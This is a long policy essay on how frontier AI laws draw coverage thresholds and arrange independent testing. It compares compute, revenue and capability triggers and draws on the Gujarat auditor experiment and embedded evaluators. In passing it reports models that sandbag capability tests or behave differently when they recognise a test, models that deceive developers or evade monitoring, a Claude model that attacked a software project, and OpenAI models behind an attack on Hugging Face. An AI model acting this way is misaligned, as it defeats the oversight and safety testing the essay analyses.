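Small listed companies have a similar exemption. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes American companies pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls. Regulators kept postponing this requirement for companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies stayed under the threshold by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders.

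Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that the exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some had faulty controls that an auditor would probably have found, and failing to fix them cost about $719 million in lost earnings. By that estimate, even the companies' own shareholders lost more from the exemption than they gained.

The EU's chemicals law avoids a single large jump in cost by raising its requirements in steps. A company must register any chemical it makes or imports in quantities of a tonne or more a year, and must supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a crude measure of danger, and the law partly allowed for that when it set deadlines for chemicals already on sale. Companies had until 2018 to register most of those they sold in small quantities, but only until 2010 to register known carcinogens, even at one tonne a year.

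### How a compute threshold works

Most frontier AI laws measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A good approximation is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses on each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

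A model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations to train. That is above the EU's 10^25 threshold for "systemic risk" and below California's 10^26 threshold for a frontier model.

Compute is a useful trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. Nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold automatically exempts developers without much money. Compute does fairly well on three criteria that California's technology department must consider when it reviews the state's definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, these are how early developers can tell whether the law covers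 them, how simple the calculation is and whether outsiders can verify it.

The calculation is becoming less simple, though. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say a compute law has to settle whether a failed training run counts, whether the computing that produced artificial training data counts, and whether every later use counts as training if a model keeps learning after release.

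A hypothetical start-up has 60 employees, had $30 million in revenue last year and has $200 million to spend this year. It trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers, adds 10 percent and brings the total to 9.9 × 10^24. The finished model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, but nobody has tested it for that.

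The start-up also used a larger open-weight model, with 500 billion active parameters, to write a trillion of those training tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this added another 10^24 operations. Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, computing used to generate artificial training data counts towards the total, which brings it to 1.09 × 10^25, just over the EU's threshold. If the start-up had trained on 13 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the total would have been about 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and the model would have been slightly weaker but just as worrying.

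Firms are more likely to bunch just below a threshold based on compute than one based on employees or revenue. A French firm that stopped at 49 workers gave up sales, whereas an AI developer can cut a tenth of its training run and lose very little ability. A cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP would therefore show only that developers could easily avoid the rules, not that the rules were expensive to follow. Economists might not be able to detect the cluster anyway, because there are so few frontier developers and many keep their figures secret.

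### Frontier models below the line

The EU and California set their compute thresholds when a larger training run seemed the main route to a better model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were already turning to other methods. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had come close to the best American models of the time with about a third of the training compute set as the EU's threshold. It had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

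The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic, most of whose 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan adds that some of these had advanced the frontier. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic has confirmed that the figure includes later training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

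Under California's law, one model over the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report on a new model applies only if that model is itself over the threshold, as National Law Review explains. Anthropic publishes such reports for its smaller models anyway. A rival with an equally capable model of the same size would have no duty to publish one.

Anthropic has a stake in Kaplan's disclosure because it is one of the companies these laws regulate. It would prefer rules based on what a model can do, and evidence against compute thresholds supports that case. The disclosure also makes a lower compute threshold look more reasonable, and a lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's competitors. Still, Anthropic knows how much compute it used, and a false figure would be risky for a company preparing to sell shares.

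Algorithms keep improving too. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 in about 15 months. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the same tenfold fall would take more than four years. Even then, models as capable as those a fixed threshold was meant to cover would eventually fall below it.

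Later training widens the gap. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. All three were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Willison (2025) records Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

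California's total includes reinforcement learning, but it leaves out most of the computing used to train other models that a developer builds on. The law doesn't say whether a large model's training counts when a developer distils it into a small one. A developer can also download an open-weight model and train it further. Because California defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself uses, a start-up that adds a dangerous ability to someone else's 10^26-operation model would probably fall outside the law.

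Models can improve without extra training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many do better when they have more computing time to work on a question. They also ask whether dozens of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train.

### A fixed line drifts both ways

David Sacks makes the opposite complaint, that compute thresholds catch too many developers. In October 2026 he attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations,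 about 100 times the threshold.

Kaplan's figures, published four days after those later remarks, weaken this argument. If most of this year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is less than ten times below them. But Sacks is probably right about the trend, since more start-ups will be able to afford 10^25 operations as chips get cheaper. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise predicts that more developers could cross even California's higher threshold.

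Both complaints can be true, because cheaper chips let poorer firms cross a fixed compute threshold while better algorithms let a growing number of dangerous models stay under it. Raising the threshold solves Sacks's problem but exempts more dangerous models, and lowering it does the reverse. The $100 million cost condition in California's SB 1047 would have kept the law from reaching poorer firms as chips got cheaper, but it would also have exempted every dangerous model that cost less than that to train.

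A compute threshold can even favour incumbents directly. Suppose a leading developer's secret methods let it train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, while a newcomer whose methods are a year behind needs six times as many, 3 × 10^26, to train an equally capable one. In California, only the newcomer's model would count as a frontier model.

### Other ways to draw the line

The table compares compute with the main alternatives and applies each to the start-up. The last row describes a hypothetical combination.

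| Trigger | Who must comply | How to avoid it | Danger it misses | Is the start-up covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations (EU) | Developers of large models, and others the Commission designates | Train slightly less | Small, efficient models, unless the Commission acts | Just, because of the artificial data |
| More than 10^26 operations (California) | Developers of very large models | Train less, or build on another developer's model | Most efficient frontier models | No |
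| More than $500 million in revenue | Established sellers | Release before earning much | Rich or skilled firms with few sales | No |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | The largest developers | Split spending among companies | Dangerous models that are cheap to build | No |
| A dangerous ability | Anyone whose model has it | Don't look for it, or hide it | Abilities that no test covers | Yes, if someone tests the model |
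| A short test above 10^24 operations, and a full review after a bad result | Many developers for the test, few for the review | Hide the ability, or train below the line | Very small models, and harm before testing | Yes |

Revenue is the easiest of these to measure, and a revenue threshold clearly benefits small firms. Few firms would turn away customers to stay under $500 million, since compliance seems to cost only a tiny fraction of that. California also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the rules by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

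But a revenue threshold can miss a new developer that finishes a dangerous model before it sells anything. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion although it had no product. California still requires developers below its revenue threshold to publish a report on any model above 10^26 operations, but the start-up in the example is below both thresholds, so it has no obligations.

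### Regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They stress that the figure is only an illustration. Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would rarely need to change the threshold.

Their approach also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a spy steal a powerful training method, or quietly abolish the committee that checks its safety decisions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is another example. OpenAI found that a combination of its models was responsible, including one it had not yet released, according to KQED. A rule that examined each model at release could miss such dangers.

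A developer would gain little by splitting its spending among several companies to stay under a threshold, because courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a split would be obvious because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers.

A spending threshold would help small firms and mid-sized challengers to the leaders even more than most compute thresholds would. Safety is also a reason to treat large firms more strictly, because a flaw in a model used by hundreds of millions of people can do far more damage than the same flaw in a model with a thousand users.

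That reasoning fails when one user can cause a disaster. The start-up spends a fifth of the threshold amount, so nobody would examine its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that if dangerous abilities spread to many cheap models, rules for the largest firms would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

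A capability trigger is based directly on what a model can do, for example whether it can give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. It treats equally capable models alike, whoever made them. Several leading companies already use such triggers in their safety policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for government. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft would let officials block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That standard would be hard to meet, since officials would have to predict a disaster.

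Of the single triggers, only a capability trigger is aimed at the danger a start-up actually poses. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings expensive duties. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the capability tests, or a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently.

A pure capability rule does not automatically exempt small firms from the fixed cost of testing, because even an honest developer has to pay for a test to prove that its model is harmless.

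OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a cheaper measure, based partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but thinks it is inadequate by itself. The measure ignores reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it could push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well those models can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new systems.

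### A cheap test first

How a law combines its triggers affects how many dangerous models it misses. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. If meeting either threshold were enough, the law would cover more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. The EU's rules are more flexible. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, and a developer above that line can argue that its model is not one. This resembles the EU's treatment of carcinogens, but it works only if officials hear about the dangerous model in time.

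A more reliable arrangement would give every model above a low compute threshold a short test, and fully review only those with worrying results. Suppose 200 models a year exceed 10^24 operations, a short test costs $50,000 and a full review costs $2 million. Reviewing every model would cost $400 million. Testing all 200 and fully reviewing the five with worrying results would cost $20 million. The start-up would pay $50,000 to learn that its model was dangerous, and the developers of the other 195 models would avoid the full review.

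This also removes the incentive to avoid finding out what a model can do, because every developer above the lower threshold has to run the test. The test would not catch a model that hides its abilities, or one stolen before it is tested. A useful test of biological dangers may also cost more than $50,000, in which case the saving would be smaller.

California may soon reduce its exemptions. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If "all" includes the smallest start-ups, the effect on competition will depend on how much the baseline costs. Most of them could afford a short test and a way to report accidents, but not the full duties of a frontier developer.

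Even a low compute threshold would need regular changes. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a model as capable as the start-up's will take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations next year and 3 × 10^23 the year after, which would put it below the threshold for even the short test. California's technology department must recommend changes to the state's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. A year's delay in passing a bill could leave the threshold six times too high.

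## Who should test frontier models, who should pay, and who should see the results?

A short test can spare small developers a full review only if the tester reports bad results honestly. A tester paid by the developer has a reason not to. Economists have measured the effect of this conflict of interest in an experiment with Indian factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement at 473 factories. They picked about half at random for a new system with four parts:

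- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the job properly. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' pollution readings.
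- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked less suspicious than very low ones. The new system reduced false reports by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting auditors who were more honest.

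Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator punished them most severely.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all the parts. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but they think the parts depend on each other. For example, a higher fee wouldn't keep an auditor honest if the factory could still offer a bribe and nobody checked the readings.

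Under the old system, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. These safeguards didn't keep auditors honest while the factories were hiring them.

### Auditors that AI companies choose

Under the White House accord, each of the six companies hires its own auditor, much as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements for auditors, but she is right about the gap. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee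 review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Stan.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and let outside assessors work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they evaluate.

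According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

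METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November, shows how much redaction can matter. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it described in its October announcement. Work on the report began in August, which may explain the difference.

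Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a safety reason if you fear a race, but a company protecting its lead would also give it. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to show them the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted on the company's behalf that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

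Redactions aren't always so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports almost no omissions that were important to its conclusions. Outside review can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing one section of an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

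### OpenAI's pilot

Altman had also promised outside researchers employee-level access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the access appears much more restricted than he had promised.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gives detailed terms for its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings.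 Transluce promises to report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Apollo has already used that right to warn that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

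The table compares these arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester? | Who pays the tester? | Does anyone repeat the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Not routinely |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | A central fund | Yes, a fifth of readings |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Not required |
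| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not Anthropic, though it supplies free AI use | None announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not OpenAI, though it covers computing costs | None announced |

METR and Transluce have removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. But the developer still chooses them, controls what they see and can decline to invite them back. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

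*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this objection and adds that METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its November report studied one of the most complicated companies in the world. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the report took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person.

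There is no evidence that any of these assessors has softened a finding, and METR and Apollo have both publicly described limits that embarrassed their hosts. But Gujarat's auditors weren't unusually dishonest, and a system that depends on assessors having exceptional integrity is fragile.

### How much of the Gujarat system would work for AI?

Random assignment and payment from a common fund would be the easiest parts to copy. A public body could keep a list of qualified testers, collect money from developers and assign a tester to each model. The list would be short at first, and testers would have to declare any work they had done for a developer.

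Tests of frontier models would be harder to repeat than tests of chimney emissions. A second engineer can sample the same chimney a week later and expect a similar number. METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so two honest teams might reach different conclusions. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could then encourage testers to guess its conclusions. Second teams would be most useful for repeatable tests, such as checking whether a model can break into a particular network.

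The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could shut a factory down. An auditor for an AI developer can write an honest report, but under the accord no official has to act on it.

### Tests that the public pays for

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests frontier models at taxpayers' expense, so it has less reason to please developers than a tester that needs them as paying customers. But it started with no legal power to demand a model, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given it the pre-release access they had promised. Access has improved since. The institute has also published unwelcome results, including those from its tests of the Claude model that attacked a real software project.

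Public testing could help new firms a great deal because most of the cost of a good test is in designing it. Suppose a test for biological dangers costs $5 million to develop and $50,000 to run on each model. If ten developers each build their own, they spend $50.5 million in total. If the government builds one for all of them, the total falls to $5.5 million, and a start-up pays $50,000 or nothing instead of $5.05 million. The largest developers gain less because they have already built their own tests.

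Taxpayers need not pay for all of this. Suppose a testing office costs $100 million a year and the developers it covers have $100 billion in combined revenue. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would cover the office's costs. A start-up with $30 million in revenue would pay $30,000, and a company with $65 billion in revenue would pay $65 million. If ten developers split the bill equally instead, each would pay $10 million, which is a third of the start-up's revenue. Legislators should write the rate into law so that a large developer can't threaten to withhold money from an office whose findings it dislikes.

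A public tester could still become a bottleneck, as Europe's notified bodies did for medical devices. AI companies pay specialists far more than governments usually can, so a testing office may be short of staff. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait before a test begins is

wait = T × u/(1 − u),

where T is the average length of a test and u is the share of the time that the testers are busy. If a test takes four weeks and the testers are busy half the time, the average wait is four weeks. If they are busy 80 percent of the time, it is 16 weeks, and at 90 percent it is 36. Staff who seem to have too little to do are therefore what keeps a start-up from running out of money in the queue.

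Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model also come too late for some dangers, such as the Hugging Face attack. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model can't examine.

Embedded assessors can look at these things, but they would be a heavy burden on a small firm, since six of them would add a tenth to the number of people in a 60-person start-up's office. It makes sense to place them permanently only at the largest developers and to send small firms the test. Even at a large company, they need real access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

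### Do published grades make anyone safer?

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of safety results that work because the public can see them. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants an A, B or C to display at the entrance. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared hospital admissions there with those in the rest of California and found that the grades cut admissions for food-related illness by 20 percent. Inspection scores also rose, and customers began to favour cleaner restaurants.

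In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with illnesses that doctors must report by law. The results no longer showed that grading had reduced illness. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history before grading began, so cases there would have fallen even without it. The same method also showed an "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading.

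The later study is more convincing because a drop in illness caused by the grades shouldn't appear in places that didn't introduce them. Customers may still have responded to the grades, but there is no good evidence that the grades reduced illness. In Gujarat, pollution fell even though auditors sent their reports to the factory and the regulator, not to the public. A grade would probably do even less for frontier AI, since many of the people a dangerous model might harm never choose whether to use it.

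Better reasons to publish results are that outsiders can check whether the tester did a good job and newcomers can learn what they will have to show. For both purposes, the regulator should publish the dangers it tests for, the pass mark, the general method and the overall result. It should also publish who chose and paid the tester, and what the developer refused to show or later removed.

Some details should stay private:

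- Exact test questions, because a developer could train its model to do badly on those questions while keeping the dangerous ability. Old questions could become public once the tester replaces them.
- Prompts that got dangerous answers from a model, and the answers themselves.
- Flaws in software that engineers haven't yet fixed.
- Trade secrets such as training methods, unless they are needed to understand a danger.

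A regulator should still see all the test results in confidence. Otherwise a developer can call an inconvenient result a trade secret, and nobody else can check whether it is one. Secrecy can also last longer than it is useful, as it did when the confidentiality of files delayed lighter rules for contact lenses.

Attackers will target whoever holds these details. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key in March 2026 that let them use public models, and probed its systems in May, though it believes they got no sensitive information. *Certified Safe* recommends strong information and personnel security at the regulator, partly to protect competition. A leak could reveal one developer's methods to another, and a start-up with a single good idea might lose its only advantage.

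### Cheaper and quicker approval for newcomers

A government that requires approval can reduce the burden on newcomers without lowering the standard, for example by waiving the fee. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data, but it waives the fee for a small company's first application. There seems to be no good study of whether the waiver brings in firms that would otherwise have stayed out. The effect is probably small for drugs, since clinical trials cost much more than the fee.

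A waiver could matter more in AI, where testing might be a large part of a follower's costs. It is also safer than an exemption, because a small firm with a dangerous model still has to have it tested.

Provisional approval lets a product go on sale before all the evidence is in. Since 1992 the FDA has allowed this for drugs that treat serious diseases, if early signs such as a shrinking tumour suggest that the drug works. The company must then complete a further trial. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way more than five years earlier. The further trials had shown that the drug helped patients live longer or better in only 43 percent of those uses.

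Withdrawing a provisional approval can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a large trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A 2022 law lets the FDA require the follow-up trial to be under way before it grants such approval.

For AI, a provisional licence could limit a new model to a certain number of users or to low-risk tasks, much as California lets driverless cars carry passengers in some places before others. A start-up would earn some money while it gathered evidence. The licence should expire on a fixed date unless the developer provides that evidence, so that the regulator doesn't have to fight to end it. A provisional licence makes no sense for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

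A regulator could also set dates for deciding whether a type of model still needs strict approval. Moving familiar medical devices into less strictly regulated classes brought in new firms, but the FDA often took years to do it. Scheduled reviews alone might not change much. Many American states require periodic reviews of licensing, yet Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years of a state removing an occupational licence. Licence holders have a strong reason to defend their licences at review hearings, which few other people attend.

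The requirement could instead lapse automatically unless the regulator gives evidence that the danger remains. That would suit models that can only exploit flaws in today's software, but not ones that can help someone make a biological virus.

### Rules for the regulator

Other safeguards limit what the regulator can do. The table gives the most relevant evidence for each from the industries in earlier sections.

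| Safeguard | Evidence | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Approval of new kinds of device seemed faster where the FDA had issued guidelines | Fairly good on speed |
| Review deadlines | Drug reviews got faster, but approvals just before a deadline had more safety problems | Good on speed, disputed on safety |
| No test of market need | Airlines entered and fares fell after 1978, with no clear loss of safety | Good |
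| No seats for incumbents on deciding boards | Dentists on a state board tried to stop cheaper teeth whitening | One case, with no measured effect |
| Equal duties for existing products | An exemption let Boeing's 737 MAX go without modern crew alerts | One case on safety, mostly theory on entry |

A deadline works best if missing it has a consequence for the regulator rather than the public. For example, the regulator could be required to refund the fee and explain the delay publicly, but the model would still have to wait. This would put some pressure on a slow regulator without releasing a dangerous model by default. There is no direct evidence on how well this would work for AI.

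Incumbents can be kept off the deciding board and still advise it. Their engineers know the technology better than most officials do, and they can give evidence in public. The board will need members who understand frontier models, and many of them will have worked for a leading developer. A waiting period before they can judge their old employer or its rivals would help, though it would also shrink a small pool of experts.

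Equal duties would matter less for AI models, which developers soon replace, and they wouldn't remove open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose using private companies as regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. Private regulators could pay competitive salaries and try different methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

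*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that met a private regulator's standards would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Nobody would need permission to release a model, so the scheme would not be a legal barrier to entry. But the protection would be worth most to a rich company with many users. A start-up has few assets to lose in court, so it might not join, even if its model were dangerous.

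Competition between regulators could help newcomers by letting them choose a cheaper or faster one, but regulators might also compete by being lenient. Both proposals acknowledge this risk, and Ball's includes safeguards against it.

Experience in other industries suggests a serious danger that testers who compete for customers will be lenient. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages do the testing. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third big credit-rating agency gained market share, the two established agencies gave companies higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a dangerous artificial hip and found a European notified body willing to certify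 it.

The threat of losing a licence may not be enough to keep a private regulator honest. Gujarat could take away a dishonest auditor's certificate, but that didn't stop the false reports. The threat would be even weaker for a regulator meant to prevent AI catastrophes, which are so rare that it could be careless for years before anyone noticed.

A government could remove much of private regulators' incentive to be lenient by assigning them to developers at random and paying them from a common fund. But then a start-up couldn't choose a cheaper or faster regulator, and allowing that choice was one of the main reasons for having several.
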